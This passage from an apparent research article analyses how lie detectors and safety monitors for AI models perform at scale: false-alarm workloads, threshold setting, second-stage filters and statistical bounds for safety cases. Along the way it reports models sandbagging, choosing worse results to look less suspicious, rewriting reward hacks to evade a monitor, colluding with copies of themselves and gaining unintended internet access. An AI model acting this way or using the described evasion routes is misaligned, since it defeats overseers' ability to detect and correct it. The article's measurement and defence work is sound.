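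If that precision applies to a mix in which 4.8% of responses are deceptive, the FPR is about 1%. A monitor with the same error rates, run on the million transcripts with 100 lies, would catch 84 lies and raise 9,999 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 81% to 0.8%. Anyone quoting a precision figure should therefore give the base rate with it.

### Fixing the threshold

A low FPR takes a lot of honest data to establish. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out the minimum. Suppose the team sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* honest transcripts. If more than a share α of all honest transcripts really score above that threshold, the chance that none of the *m* did is less than (1 − α)^*m*. For 95% confidence that the FPR is at most α, this chance must be no more than 5%, so

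*m* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

For an FPR of 5%, that means 59 transcripts; for 0.1%, 2,995; and for the 0.04% in the example, about 7,500. The transcripts must be independent of one another and come from the same population as those the detector will check in use.

The second condition is easy to break. Gao tested activation probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the output of an agent's tools, and had them predict whether the agent would carry out those instructions. Thresholds meant to flag 10% of the safe cases flagged 18.7% and 20.0% in the test. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. These probes forecast harmful actions rather than lies, but lie detectors use thresholds in the same way. In the million-transcript example, a similar doubling of the FPR would add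 more than 800 hours of reading.

### What counts as one alarm

The workload formula uses rates per transcript, but many detectors score every statement or every step of an agent's work. If a transcript has *n* steps and false alarms occur independently at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − FPR)^*n*. At 1% per step and 100 steps, that is 63%. In the example, a team that opened every transcript containing a flagged step would read about 634,000 falsely flagged transcripts, which would take about 53,000 hours. To keep the rate per transcript at 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01%.

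In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in the same transcripts, which somewhat reduces the number of transcripts flagged by mistake. Gao shows that if we don't know how strongly they cluster, we can only say that the false-alarm rate per transcript is between the rate per step and *n* times that rate, where *n* is the number of steps in the transcript.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how often false alarms occur over whole conversations. In the experiment, an agent had to keep a secret, such as an access token, while another agent pressed for it over as many as 20 rounds. A probe scored each of the first agent's calls (single requests to the model) before the model wrote any output. Raghav set the alarm threshold so that 5% of calls in harmless control conversations exceeded it. Conversations in which the agent never gave in had a median length of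 23 calls. If alarms were independent, about 69% of these conversations would have contained at least one, but the measured figure was 59%.

Even a very low false alarm rate per step can flag a large share of transcripts. To label the steps in BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge each one against four kinds of sabotage. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, Haiku wrongly reported sabotage in 249 of 194,756 judgements on honest runs, or 0.13%. These errors affected 149 of the 626 honest runs, or 24%. The same study compared its probes at a 1% false positive rate, also measured per step. The honest runs averaged 78 steps, so if false alarms were independent, a 1% rate would put at least one in 54% of the runs.

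A reader could look at just the flagged step instead, in which case *N* is the number of steps. This works if the step can be judged by itself, but in BashArena it often can't, because many of the honest tasks call for actions that resemble sabotage. Honest Qwen agents read or edited the firewall's list of permitted addresses in 428 runs, and some agents switched the firewall off while debugging and restored it later. The reader can tell whether such a step was legitimate only from the text of the user's task, which has a median length of more than 5,000 characters.

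Long transcripts also give the detector more chances to catch a lie, so a team should measure both rates on whole transcripts. In Raghav's results, the threshold based on single calls caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. But a stricter threshold, chosen so that only about one innocent conversation in 20 contained an alarm, caught 26% of the leaking conversations by the first leak. When set on the conversations used to train the probe, the stricter threshold flagged 29% of innocent test conversations instead of 5%.

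### Reading from the top of a ranked list

Instead of setting a threshold, a team can sort a batch of transcripts by score and read down from the top until its time runs out. The workload then can't exceed the team's capacity, even if the scores drift after a model update. If the team has time for 480 transcripts out of a million, it needs to know the share of lies that the detector places in the top 480, which is roughly the detector's TPR at an FPR of 0.04%. The team can't learn much about that share from the detector's AUROC.

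Ranking works only if the detector's scores separate the most suspicious items finely. On BashArena, the GPT-6.1 Sol monitor gave its maximum score to between 4.6% and 11.9% of harmless steps. At that rate, at least 46,000 harmless items in a batch of a million would tie for first place, and a reader with time for 480 would in effect be choosing among them at random. Sorting transcripts by their highest-scoring step also puts too many long ones near the top, because they have more steps that might score high by chance.

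Ranking produces 480 transcripts to read whether the batch contains no lies or thousands. A fixed threshold produces more alarms when there are more lies, but if lies are rare, the increase is too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Among 999,900 honest transcripts at an FPR of 1%, the number of false alarms varies by chance by about 100 (one standard deviation), while all the lies together add 73 alarms. With either method, someone has to read the transcripts to learn whether there are any lies.

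Ranking a batch of transcripts also requires waiting until the batch is complete, so it suits monitoring after the fact. For example, Anthropic lists automatic offline monitoring of internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, among its safeguards. An operator who wants to stop an agent before its next step has to set a threshold beforehand.

### Adding a second filter

Suppose a slower and more accurate filter checks the 10,072 flagged transcripts before any person sees them, and keeps 90% of the lies and 5% of the false alarms. The readers then receive 66 lies and 500 false alarms. Precision rises from 0.7% to about 12%, and reading time falls from 840 hours to 47, but the filter discards seven lies that the first detector had caught.

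The 90% and 5% have to be measured on transcripts that the first detector flagged. An honest transcript that one detector wrongly flagged is probably unusual in some way, and another detector may well flag it too. Raghav paired his probe with a text check and counted an alarm only if both flagged the same conversation. With false alarms held to one innocent conversation in 20, the best pairing caught 9 of 38 leaking conversations, and the probe alone caught 10. At such a strict setting the text check missed most leaks, so requiring both to flag a conversation discarded leaks that the probe had caught.

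*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports better results from combining a probe with a language model. The probe scored every conversation, and those with inconclusive scores went to the language model. The language model classified these conversations itself, whereas Raghav's text check could only cancel the probe's alarms. The pair consistently did better than either alone for the same amount of compute. Adding a small model that was worse than the probe still helped, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

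Raghav recommends passing alarms to a reviewer with different information, such as a person, a stronger model or a check on the agent's drafted reply. The step labels in the FIBS study support this. Hollinsworth and colleagues took 40 disputed steps from a representative sample of SHADE-Arena and had Claude Opus 5.5 settle them from the full transcript, including the agent's reasoning. Haiku's original labels, based on the step alone, matched Opus's on 9 of the 40. Its labels matched on 12 when it was asked again with the same information, and on 22 when it also saw the agent's reasoning for that step. A second filter that reads the chain of thought may therefore add more than a second opinion on the same text. On BashArena, though, showing Haiku the reasoning helped little more than asking it again.

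With a second filter in place, false alarms at the first stage use computing time but no reading time. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* gives this as one reason for the design, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone. The team can therefore loosen the first threshold. On SHADE-Arena with the Qwen agent, raising the FPR from 1% to 5% lifted the best FIBS probe's TPR from 73% to 94%.

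If those were rates per transcript, the 5% setting would send the second filter about 50,000 of the million transcripts. A filter that keeps 90% of lies and 5% of false alarms would then pass on 84 lies instead of 66, but also 2,500 false alarms instead of 500, and reading everything it passed on would take 215 hours. It would have to let through only 1% of the false alarms to bring their number back to 500. The second filter's FPR therefore limits how far the team can loosen the first.

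### What developers have found at scale

Anthropic has searched far larger collections in two stages. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, it was looking for cases where its models had reached the open internet. The sweep flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts (1.9%) for closer review. Reading them at five minutes each would have taken people about 767,000 hours. Anthropic used its own models and interpretability tools to work out what had happened, but an incident from January still came to light only in August.

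A second search left far fewer transcripts for people to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors had some 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models while a setting meant for internal use was switched on. The setting disabled both blocking and logging by the bioweapon filter, so nothing it would have flagged reached a reviewer. Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message the contractors had sent. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Staff then read 62 conversations with high-risk flags, excluding those of official testers, and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

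Sixty-two conversations take about five hours to read at the example's pace, so searching 100 million transcripts is practical if the automated stages are selective enough. Neither search was for lies, and the flag counts do not show how many real cases the first stage missed. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* asked developers to publish evidence of how well their monitoring works at scale, and to say whether speed, accuracy or the FPR matters most to them. Without this information, outside researchers have to guess what FPR a developer could tolerate.

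### When a missed lie is forgivable

A review team usually wants to know whether a model lies about something, and doesn't need to catch every lie. If the model tells *k* lies and the detector catches each independently, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − TPR)^*k*. At a TPR of 73.2%, the chance is 98% for three lies.

This lets the team accept a lower TPR in exchange for a lower FPR. Raghav's stricter threshold flagged 21% of leaking calls and 0.1% of the calls in innocent conversations. A lie detector with those rates per transcript would catch 21 of the 100 lies in the example and leave reviewers with 85 hours of reading instead of 840. If the lies all came from one bad habit, 21 examples would be plenty. Even if a habit produced only 10 lies, there would be a 91% chance that at least one was flagged.

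The formula fails when the misses share a cause. A detector might catch every lie of one kind and none of another. If it is tested on equal numbers of both, its measured TPR is 50%, and the formula gives a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of ten lies. But if all ten lies are of the same kind, and either kind is equally likely, the detector catches all of them or none, so the real chance is 50%.

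The FIBS results show a milder form of this. At the median TPR across the eight model organisms, 40%, a detector would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of ten lies. For the maths organism, whose TPR is 5%, the chance is about 40%. The detector will still catch such a habit if the model lies often enough, but the few catches will be scattered among many false alarms.

Repetition doesn't help when the TPR for that kind of lie is zero. FAR.AI's team built an example by training a model to collude with copies of itself. As a monitor, it judges the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately. But it recognises its own transcripts without any label, and it always declares those that show it helping with bioweapons safe, so even a thousand of them would produce no alarm. The faulty setting on Anthropic's contractor pipeline accidentally had the same effect, suppressing every flag for months.

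A team that relies on repeated lies should therefore use the TPR for each kind of lie it cares about, not the average. It can also run two detectors with different weaknesses and review every transcript that either one flags. In the example, a second detector with an FPR of 1% could add as many as 9,999 false alarms, so this is practical only with very low FPRs or a later filtering step.

Sorting alarms by cause saves time, but it can lead reviewers to miss real sabotage. Nearly all of Haiku's false positives on honest BashArena runs involved changes to the firewall, so a reviewer who had seen a few might dismiss the rest unread. Disabling the firewall is also one of the benchmark's four sabotage tasks, and a reviewer who dismissed all firewall alarms would miss every instance of it.

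### Whether a reader can confirm an alarm

So far the example has assumed that a reviewer can tell in five minutes whether a transcript contains a lie. That is reasonable when the evidence is in the transcript, as when an agent reports that its tests passed just after a tool reported that they failed. The assumption fails when the evidence is only in the model's activations. The Bird Labs organism's lie reads just like an honest denial, so a careful reviewer would have to dismiss a correct alarm or accept it on trust.

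*AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises a late-2025 audit in which accepting alarms without checking them worked badly. The auditors had to identify which of five models were sandbagging. Three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. Without the ability to train the models, the auditors classified one of the five correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. Deception probes pointed to deception in Cedar, a sandbagging model that reading transcripts had failed to expose. But the probes also fired on the harmless habits, and their scores were poorly calibrated, so the auditors had little reason to trust the correct alarm.

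In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that such evidence will rarely persuade anyone else either. He is concerned with decisions that cost a developer a lot, such as withdrawing a model or spending much more on safety. He considers a deception probe that fires more often when the model gets a fake chance to escape or is asked about its work on alignment research. He doubts that this would persuade decision-makers, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the method. He thinks the case would have to "bottom out in some sort of behavioral evidence" that many people can understand.

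He allows that internal and behavioural evidence together might be enough, if a tool could read a model's internal reasoning and the malicious parts of that reasoning also predicted what the model did. Internal evidence might also help people interpret behaviour they can already see, for example by supporting the view that an act of sabotage was deliberate. An alarm that only some people believe is still useful, because staff who believe it can tighten the controls on the model, and a developer can commit in advance to a particular response.

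One reader replied that researchers who study model internals should take the post as a challenge to communicate better, until "our deception probe is firing suspiciously" alarms the people who need to hear it. Another called for more work on demonstrations and on outreach within organisations. Better explanation would help with a probe that has a good record, but it wouldn't help much with the detector in the example, because 99 of every 100 of its alarms are false. A sceptical manager would be right to ask about that.

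For transcript review, Greenblatt's most useful suggestion is to treat an alarm as a lead and look for evidence in the model's behaviour. If the Bird Labs denial raised an alarm, a reviewer could ask the model ordinary questions about renting computing power. On questions kept out of its training, the model organism recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free-tier customers. A reviewer can understand that comparison without knowing what a probe is. Greenblatt cautions that, with enough effort, one might find inputs that make any model look bad. Running the same search on a model that raised no alarm would be a sensible control.

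Following up a lead takes longer than reading a transcript. If it takes an hour instead of five minutes, the same staff can handle only a twelfth as many alarms, and even the 566 that survive the second filter would take 14 working weeks. A team that expects to find lies that leave no trace in the transcript therefore needs either a much lower FPR than a team whose readers can check each claim against the transcript, or a second filter that runs the behavioural tests itself.

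## Supporting a safety case: how to bound the lies that are missed

A review team acts on the alarms a detector raises, but a safety case relies on the absence of alarms, and a detector that never flagged anything would clear every model. When a model denies having a dangerous goal and the detector doesn't flag the denial, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the detector would miss such a lie.

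Software engineers face the same problem when a program passes all its tests. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini link how much trust successful tests justify to how likely testing is to reveal the program's faults. For a lie detector, the corresponding figure is the true positive rate (TPR), and a safety case needs a lower bound on it or, equivalently, an upper bound on the false negative rate (FNR).

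### From a claim about a goal to a measured error rate

Cooney and colleagues sketch the argument that a developer would have to make. They use a notation from safety engineering in which every claim rests on evidence and stated assumptions. Their example of a top-level claim is that there is less than a 5% probability that the model believes it has a goal to self-exfiltrate, which means copying itself out of its developer's control. Nobody can check that directly, so the argument breaks it down into steps that people can examine one at a time. In outline:

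1. The model denies having the goal, and the detector doesn't flag the denial.
2. If the model believed it had the goal, the denial would be a lie, and the detector would probably have flagged it. This step needs an upper bound on the FNR.
3. A contest between two teams supplies the bound. A red team builds model organisms and collects transcripts, some of which contain lies. A blue team tries to find the lies without raising too many false alarms. The share it misses is the measured FNR.
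4. The measured FNR also applies to the real model. This requires that the red team's lies resemble the lies the developer fears, that the model doesn't make its lies easier to catch when someone is testing the detector, and that the red team presses at least as hard as real training does.

The fourth step is the hardest. Cooney and colleagues don't expect anyone to be able to make this argument with high confidence today, and they leave open whether a fully satisfactory version is possible. The first three steps are still useful for setting a requirement, because they determine which number to measure and how low it has to be.

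### How low the false negative rate must be

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the goal, as judged before running the detector. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a silent result:

P(goal | silent) = *p* × FNR / [*p* × FNR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR)]

The numerator is the chance that the model has the goal and the detector misses the lie. The other term in the denominator is the chance that the model doesn't have the goal and the detector correctly doesn't flag its denial. The formula assumes that a model with the goal would always deny it. If some such models would confess, a denial is evidence that the model doesn't have the goal, and the developer can lower *p* before running the detector.

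To bring the probability down to *q* or less, the detector needs

FNR ≤ [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (1 − FPR)

If the prior is 30%, the FPR is 5%, and the developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that the model doesn't have the goal, the highest acceptable FNR is 0.0526 × 2.33 × 0.95, or about 12%. With a 10% prior and 99.9% confidence, it is about 0.9%. The table gives the limit for other combinations, all at an FPR of 5%.

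| Prior probability of the goal | 95% claim | 99% claim | 99.9% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 8.6% | 0.86% |
| 30% | 12% | 2.2% | 0.22% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 0.96% | 0.095% |

The FPR hardly affects these limits, although it was nearly all that mattered in transcript review. Cutting the FPR from 5% to 1% raises the limit in the 30% example only from 11.7% to 12.2%.

How accurate the detector must be depends heavily on the prior. A developer who starts at 10% can make a 95% claim with a detector that misses 45% of lies, and one who starts at 4% can make it without a detector. Anyone reading a safety case should therefore ask what the prior was and where it came from. Developers can help by reporting the ratio FNR/(1 − FPR), so that readers can multiply their own prior odds by it. An FNR of 11.7% at an FPR of 5% divides any prior odds by about eight.

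Hollinsworth and colleagues' best result on a model organism was a probe that caught 94% of the Bird Labs lies at an FPR of 3%. When this probe raises no flag, the odds of a lie fall by a factor of about 16. The next table compares this result with those for their median and worst organisms, assuming the rates carry over.

| Detector's performance | A 10% prior falls to | A 50% prior falls to |
|---|---|---|
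| TPR 94%, FPR 3% (Bird Labs) | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| TPR 40%, FPR 2% (median organism) | 6.4% | 38% |
| TPR 5%, FPR 2% (maths organism) | 9.7% | 49% |

A developer with a new model doesn't know which of these organisms the model resembles. If it is equally likely to resemble any of the eight, the relevant figure is their average TPR, which is also about 40%. At that TPR, a 10% prior falls only to 6.4% when the detector flags nothing.

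Most safety cases would have to rule out several goals. If there are ten and the developer shows that each has a probability below 5%, the chance that the model has at least one could still be close to 50%. To keep the total under 5%, the developer would have to get each below about 0.5%. The FPR then matters again, because each of the ten questions could trigger a false alarm on an honest model. If the FPR is 5% per question and the errors are independent, at least one false alarm would occur 40% of the time, and the developer would have to investigate or delay a model with nothing wrong with it.

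### How much testing a bound takes

If the blue team catches every lie, the formula that set the number of honest transcripts for a threshold also gives the number of independent lies, *n*, needed for a 95% upper bound of *u* on the FNR:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *u*)

To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 5% of lies, it must be tested on 59 lies and miss none. A limit of 1% requires 299 lies, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. The two worked examples, with limits of 11.7% and 0.86%, require 25 and 349.

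If the detector misses one lie in the test, the number of lies the test needs rises from 59 to 93 for a 5% bound and from 299 to 473 for a 1% bound. Even good detectors miss occasionally, so a team should plan for a larger test than the minimum. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 lies, and one with a true miss rate of 0.2% has about a 50% chance of missing at least one of 349.

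These are small samples by the standards of safety engineering. Life-critical systems have historically had to show a probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on missions of one to ten hours. Testing alone would take about 30 million failure-free missions to establish 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence, and 3 billion to establish 10⁻⁹. Testing a lie detector for a 95% claim takes 25 lies, which a model organism can produce in minutes, but only independent lies count toward the 25.

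### Why lies from one model count for less

If a detector caught all 250 lies tested from each of the 13 model organisms that Cooney and colleagues built, treating the 3,250 lies as independent would give a 95% upper bound of 0.09% on its miss rate. But a detector that works on one organism's denials will probably catch most of that organism's lies, so catching the 250th is little evidence that it will work on a different model. If each organism counts as one trial, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), and the perfect result shows only that the detector fails on no more than about 21% of such models. The 13 organisms also cover only seven behaviours, trained into two closely related base models. If versions of the same behaviour count as one trial, the bound rises to 35%.

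A false negative rate of 21% would reduce a 30% prior to 8.5%, which is still too high to support a 95% claim, even after a perfect test. It would reduce a 10% prior to 2.4%.

Counting each organism once is too strict if the detector catches some of an organism's lies and misses others. Survey statisticians handle this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if lies from the same organism are no more alike than lies from different ones, and 1 if the detector always catches or misses them together. With *m* lies from each organism, *n* lies are worth about

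*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. In the FIBS results, the spread of TPRs across the eight organisms, from 5% to 94%, implies a ρ of about 0.3. At that value, the 3,250 lies are worth about 43. Collecting more lies from the same 13 organisms can't raise this number, because it has a ceiling of 13/0.3.

Repeated questioning of the real model has a similar limit. Suppose a detector misses every lie from 10% of models and catches half the lies from the rest. Its FNR on one question is 55%. If the developer asks ten different questions about the same goal and the errors on the remaining models are independent, the chance that the detector flags none of a lying model's answers falls to 10.1%, but more questions cannot reduce it below 10%. Asking ten questions also creates ten chances for a false alarm on an honest model.

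A developer therefore gains more from testing the detector on another unrelated organism than on another thousand lies from one already tested. Showing that a detector fails to detect lies from fewer than 11.7% of models requires tests on 25 unrelated organisms with no failures, and lowering that limit to 0.86% requires 349. The developer also needs separate evidence that each organism believes what it denies, and gathering that evidence takes the most effort.

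### Whether test lies resemble the lies feared

Even a large sample bounds the FNR only for lies like those in the test. For example, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B. Those figures combined deceptive responses written under an added instruction to deceive with responses that were deceptive without one. When the researchers separated the two, the detector distinguished instructed deception from truthful responses almost perfectly but barely recognised spontaneous deception.

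The combined figure hid the problem because it is an average weighted by the number of lies of each kind in the test. If 90% of the lies were instructed, with an AUROC of 1.00, and 10% were spontaneous, with an AUROC of 0.55, the combined figure would be 0.955. A safety case about a hidden goal concerns lies that nobody asked for, so it needs the figure for spontaneous lies alone.

The lies that matter most are strategic, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. A detector developed on simple lies might still work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues note that hoping for such generalisation has worked in many areas of machine learning, but checking it here would require the examples that researchers lack.

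A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what it believes. In an assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes a model that repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it thought its surroundings were simulated. But there were clear signs that its internet connection was real, and its behaviour was consistent with knowing this. A red team that took the chain of thought at face value would have recorded the wrong belief.

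A detector can also be right that a dangerous model isn't lying. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* points out that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned, which might involve no belief for a detector to find. Anthropic also separates coherent misalignment, in which a bad goal influences most of what a model does, from misalignment that appears only in narrow contexts. A model with the second kind might honestly deny the goal in an interview and pursue it elsewhere, much as the Bird Labs organism honestly denies its goal to free-tier customers. Neither case counts towards the FNR, because the model didn't lie. The developer has to guess which situations would make the goal active and ask its questions in them.

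### Whether a model makes its lies easier to catch in tests

A capable model might recognize when a lie detector is being tested, lie clumsily during the test and save its subtler lies for later. Suppose the detector misses 1% of lies in the test but 30% in real use. With a 30% prior and a false positive rate of 5%, a developer who sees no lie flagged would calculate a 0.4% probability that the model has the goal, instead of the correct 12%.

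Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this in lie detection, but models have behaved strategically in other tests. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of AI research skills in which the model had several submissions that scored unfairly well and deliberately chose a worse-scoring one to look less suspicious. Anthropic still considers it unlikely that the model faked its results on tests of secret-keeping, partly because the scores on its hidden-task tests follow a plausible trend across model generations.

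One countermeasure is to make the model less aware of the test. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried to suppress internal features that could lead the model to believe it was being tested, and ran most of its important evaluations with and without this intervention. A developer could try the same when testing a lie detector. But if the detector is a probe, the intervention changes the activations it reads, so the developer would have to recheck the threshold.

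Cooney and colleagues suggest another way to give a model less room to hold back: the red team can train its organisms directly to evade the detector, since it is easy to verify whether a lie has evaded it. But this training may also change what an organism believes, and the red team can then no longer prove that the organism's statements are lies.

### Whether testers press as hard as real training does

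Red teams have much less computing power, data and freedom to retrain models than the developers of leading models. If real training happens to favour lies that are hard to detect, a red team may never produce such lies, and the measured FNR will be too low. Cooney and colleagues suggest letting the red team train against the detector and try a wider range of organisms, but nobody knows how far these advantages make up for the lack of scale.

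Anthropic's tests of a different monitor show how much the share of misses found can depend on the testers' effort. This monitor looks for reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score during training by exploiting a flaw in the task. Anthropic took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be harder to detect. When Mythos Preview had one attempt at each, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still triggered a severe warning. When it had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer triggered one.

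Anthropic regards the harder version as unrealistic because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. That may be a good reason to use the lower figure, but the developer has to argue for it separately, because no test of the detector can establish how the developer trains its models.

### What doubt about the assumptions costs

A developer can include this doubt in the calculation. Let *a* be the probability that the assumptions fail so badly that the detector would miss the real model's lies. The FNR to use in Bayes' rule is then

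*a* + (1 − *a*) × measured FNR

If the measured FNR is 6%, as for Bird Labs, and the limit is 11.7%, then *a*, the chance that the assumptions fail, can be at most about 6%. For the 99.9% claim with a 10% prior, *a* can be at most 0.86%, even if the detector never missed a lie in testing. The evidence on spontaneous lies alone makes that much confidence hard to justify. Someone who thinks the assumptions have a one-in-five chance of failing can't get a 10% prior below 2.3%, however many lies the blue team catches.

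Safety engineers met a similar limit with software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini look back after 20 years on their study of several kinds of argument for dependability, including operational testing, models of how reliability grows as engineers fix faults, and designs with redundant and diverse parts. Each kind of argument could demonstrate dependability only up to a certain level. Combining them raised that level, but not enough to meet the strictest requirements. For lie detectors, a 95% claim is at least conceivable with a few dozen good organisms and a strong case for the assumptions, but a 99.9% claim would need most of its support from other sources.

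### What developers rely on instead

No developer appears to have published a safety case that relies on a lie detector, and Anthropic's risk reports use other kinds of evidence. The first report, a pilot (Anthropic, 2025), assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the report used no interpretability or other white-box methods, which look inside the model. The post approves of the attempt to say how strong each piece of evidence is, but expresses doubt that such an imprecise process could give much confidence in a model that might be trying to manipulate the results.

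METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations wouldn't make obvious. This concerns the false negative rate of the whole assessment, which neither side quantified.

In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it didn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict by studying the model in isolation, and compared this to neuroscience's inability to rule out deception in people. It relied instead on experience with earlier models, an alignment assessment and the model's limited ability to hide a goal. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining the model, and Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that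 they would have found a misaligned goal that was active in many contexts.

The same report also describes trials of Anthropic's auditing methods on deliberately misaligned models, which come closer to measuring a miss rate. Human investigators succeeded on the one model they examined. An automated audit found the problem in 7 of 10 others. It also rated all four models in another group as worse aligned than the ordinary versions, though a quick manual review then found concerning behaviour in those versions too. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

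In total, the audits missed 3 of 18 models, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 38% on the share they would miss. This figure is rough because it pools different methods, the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and only one of the 18 had a bad trait that Anthropic had put extensive effort into hiding. Still, it is the kind of estimate required to apply Bayes' rule. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis.

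The Mythos Preview update two months later argued that a misaligned model would probably have revealed its misalignment, because models are poor at keeping secrets. Anthropic gave recent models a password and told them never to reveal it, but an investigating agent could extract it from every one of them over long conversations. On SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview completed its hidden task undetected in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, up from roughly zero for earlier models.

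This is the same inference as the one from a lie detector that flags nothing, except that the whole assessment serves as the detector. Anthropic infers a low miss rate from the model's inability to hide things. It acknowledges that its hidden-task tests put the secret in the prompt, which may make the secret harder to keep than a goal acquired in training. If so, the tests make the miss rate look lower than it is.

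By August, this inference had become the core of the argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says the most important claim in Anthropic's report that month was that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Many later claims treat the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic rated the risk as low in that report, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web.

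Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but that many of the other claims would fail if it were false, as Anthropic concedes. He also gives a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice a problem. Models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only through a large retrospective review. An estimate of the miss rate therefore has to include the chance that nobody was looking for the problem.

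White-box evidence plays a supporting role in these reports. According to Mowshowitz, it provides some reassurance in August about whether models recognise tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party digest of the Mythos Preview system card, describes an analysis that linked internal features associated with concealment to episodes of reckless behaviour. The researchers were trying to understand a known failure, which is much easier than showing that an unflagged model is not concealing anything.

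### Evidence about beliefs or a wider audit

The best reason to keep working on lie detectors for safety cases is that behavioural tests cover so little of what a model does. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no harmful act. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful acts is then 0.03%, which would still allow 30,000 of them over 100 million real interactions. That bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that without a way to detect lies, a developer who wanted high confidence would have to check every high-risk situation it was worried about and rule out that the model was recognising the tests.

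Evidence about what a model believes might generalise better. A model that plans to wait for a rare opportunity has to keep track of that plan in some form, and a truthful answer about the plan would cover situations that the developer never tested. Today's models may not be able to carry out such a plan. Anthropic asked models to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 managed it when the prompt supplied an obvious source of randomness or a method for generating it, but in more realistic settings every model stopped performing the action altogether. The case for using evidence about beliefs will get stronger if later models can sustain low rates in those settings.

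However, asking a model about a goal helps only if someone thinks to ask and the model is aware of having the goal. Cooney and colleagues doubt that red-teaming lie detectors in particular is worth more than red-teaming audits in general. Model organisms with deeper hidden behaviours, built on more capable models and trained to resist detection, would improve many auditing methods at once. Cooney and colleagues suggest favouring this broader work wherever progress on lie detectors wouldn't carry over to other methods.

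A detector can also have a higher FNR if it is used within a wider audit. With the same 30% prior and 95% claim, a detector alone needs an FNR of at most 12%. Suppose an audit would miss 38% of misaligned models, the upper bound from Anthropic's trials, and would clear 95% of honest ones. If the audit finds nothing, the prior falls to about 15%, and the detector then needs an FNR of at most 29%. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe met that on one of their eight organisms, and its next-best FNR was 50%.

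This calculation is valid only if the audit and the detector fail independently. A model that is good at keeping its goal out of its chain of thought would be harder for an auditor to catch, and lies like its own would be missing from the detector's test if researchers used chain of thought to label lies. The developer should therefore measure the detector's false negative rate on model organisms that the audit missed, such as the three from Anthropic's trials.

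## Using a detector in training: how many lies it must catch

Transcript review and safety cases leave the subject model unchanged. A developer may also want to use a lie detector to train the model to lie less, because ordinary training can teach it to lie more. Much of that training rewards answers that people prefer, and someone who can't check whether a coding agent fixed a bug will often prefer the agent that says it did. Cundy estimates that examining one coding transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars, so nobody can check every answer this way. A detector could pick out the answers worth checking.

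Training with a lie detector can make a model honest, but it can also teach the model to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models with detectors of different strengths, and some runs produced honest models while others produced evasive ones. How many lies a detector must catch depends on how the developer uses it and how much the training explores ways to evade it.

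### Ways a detector can enter training

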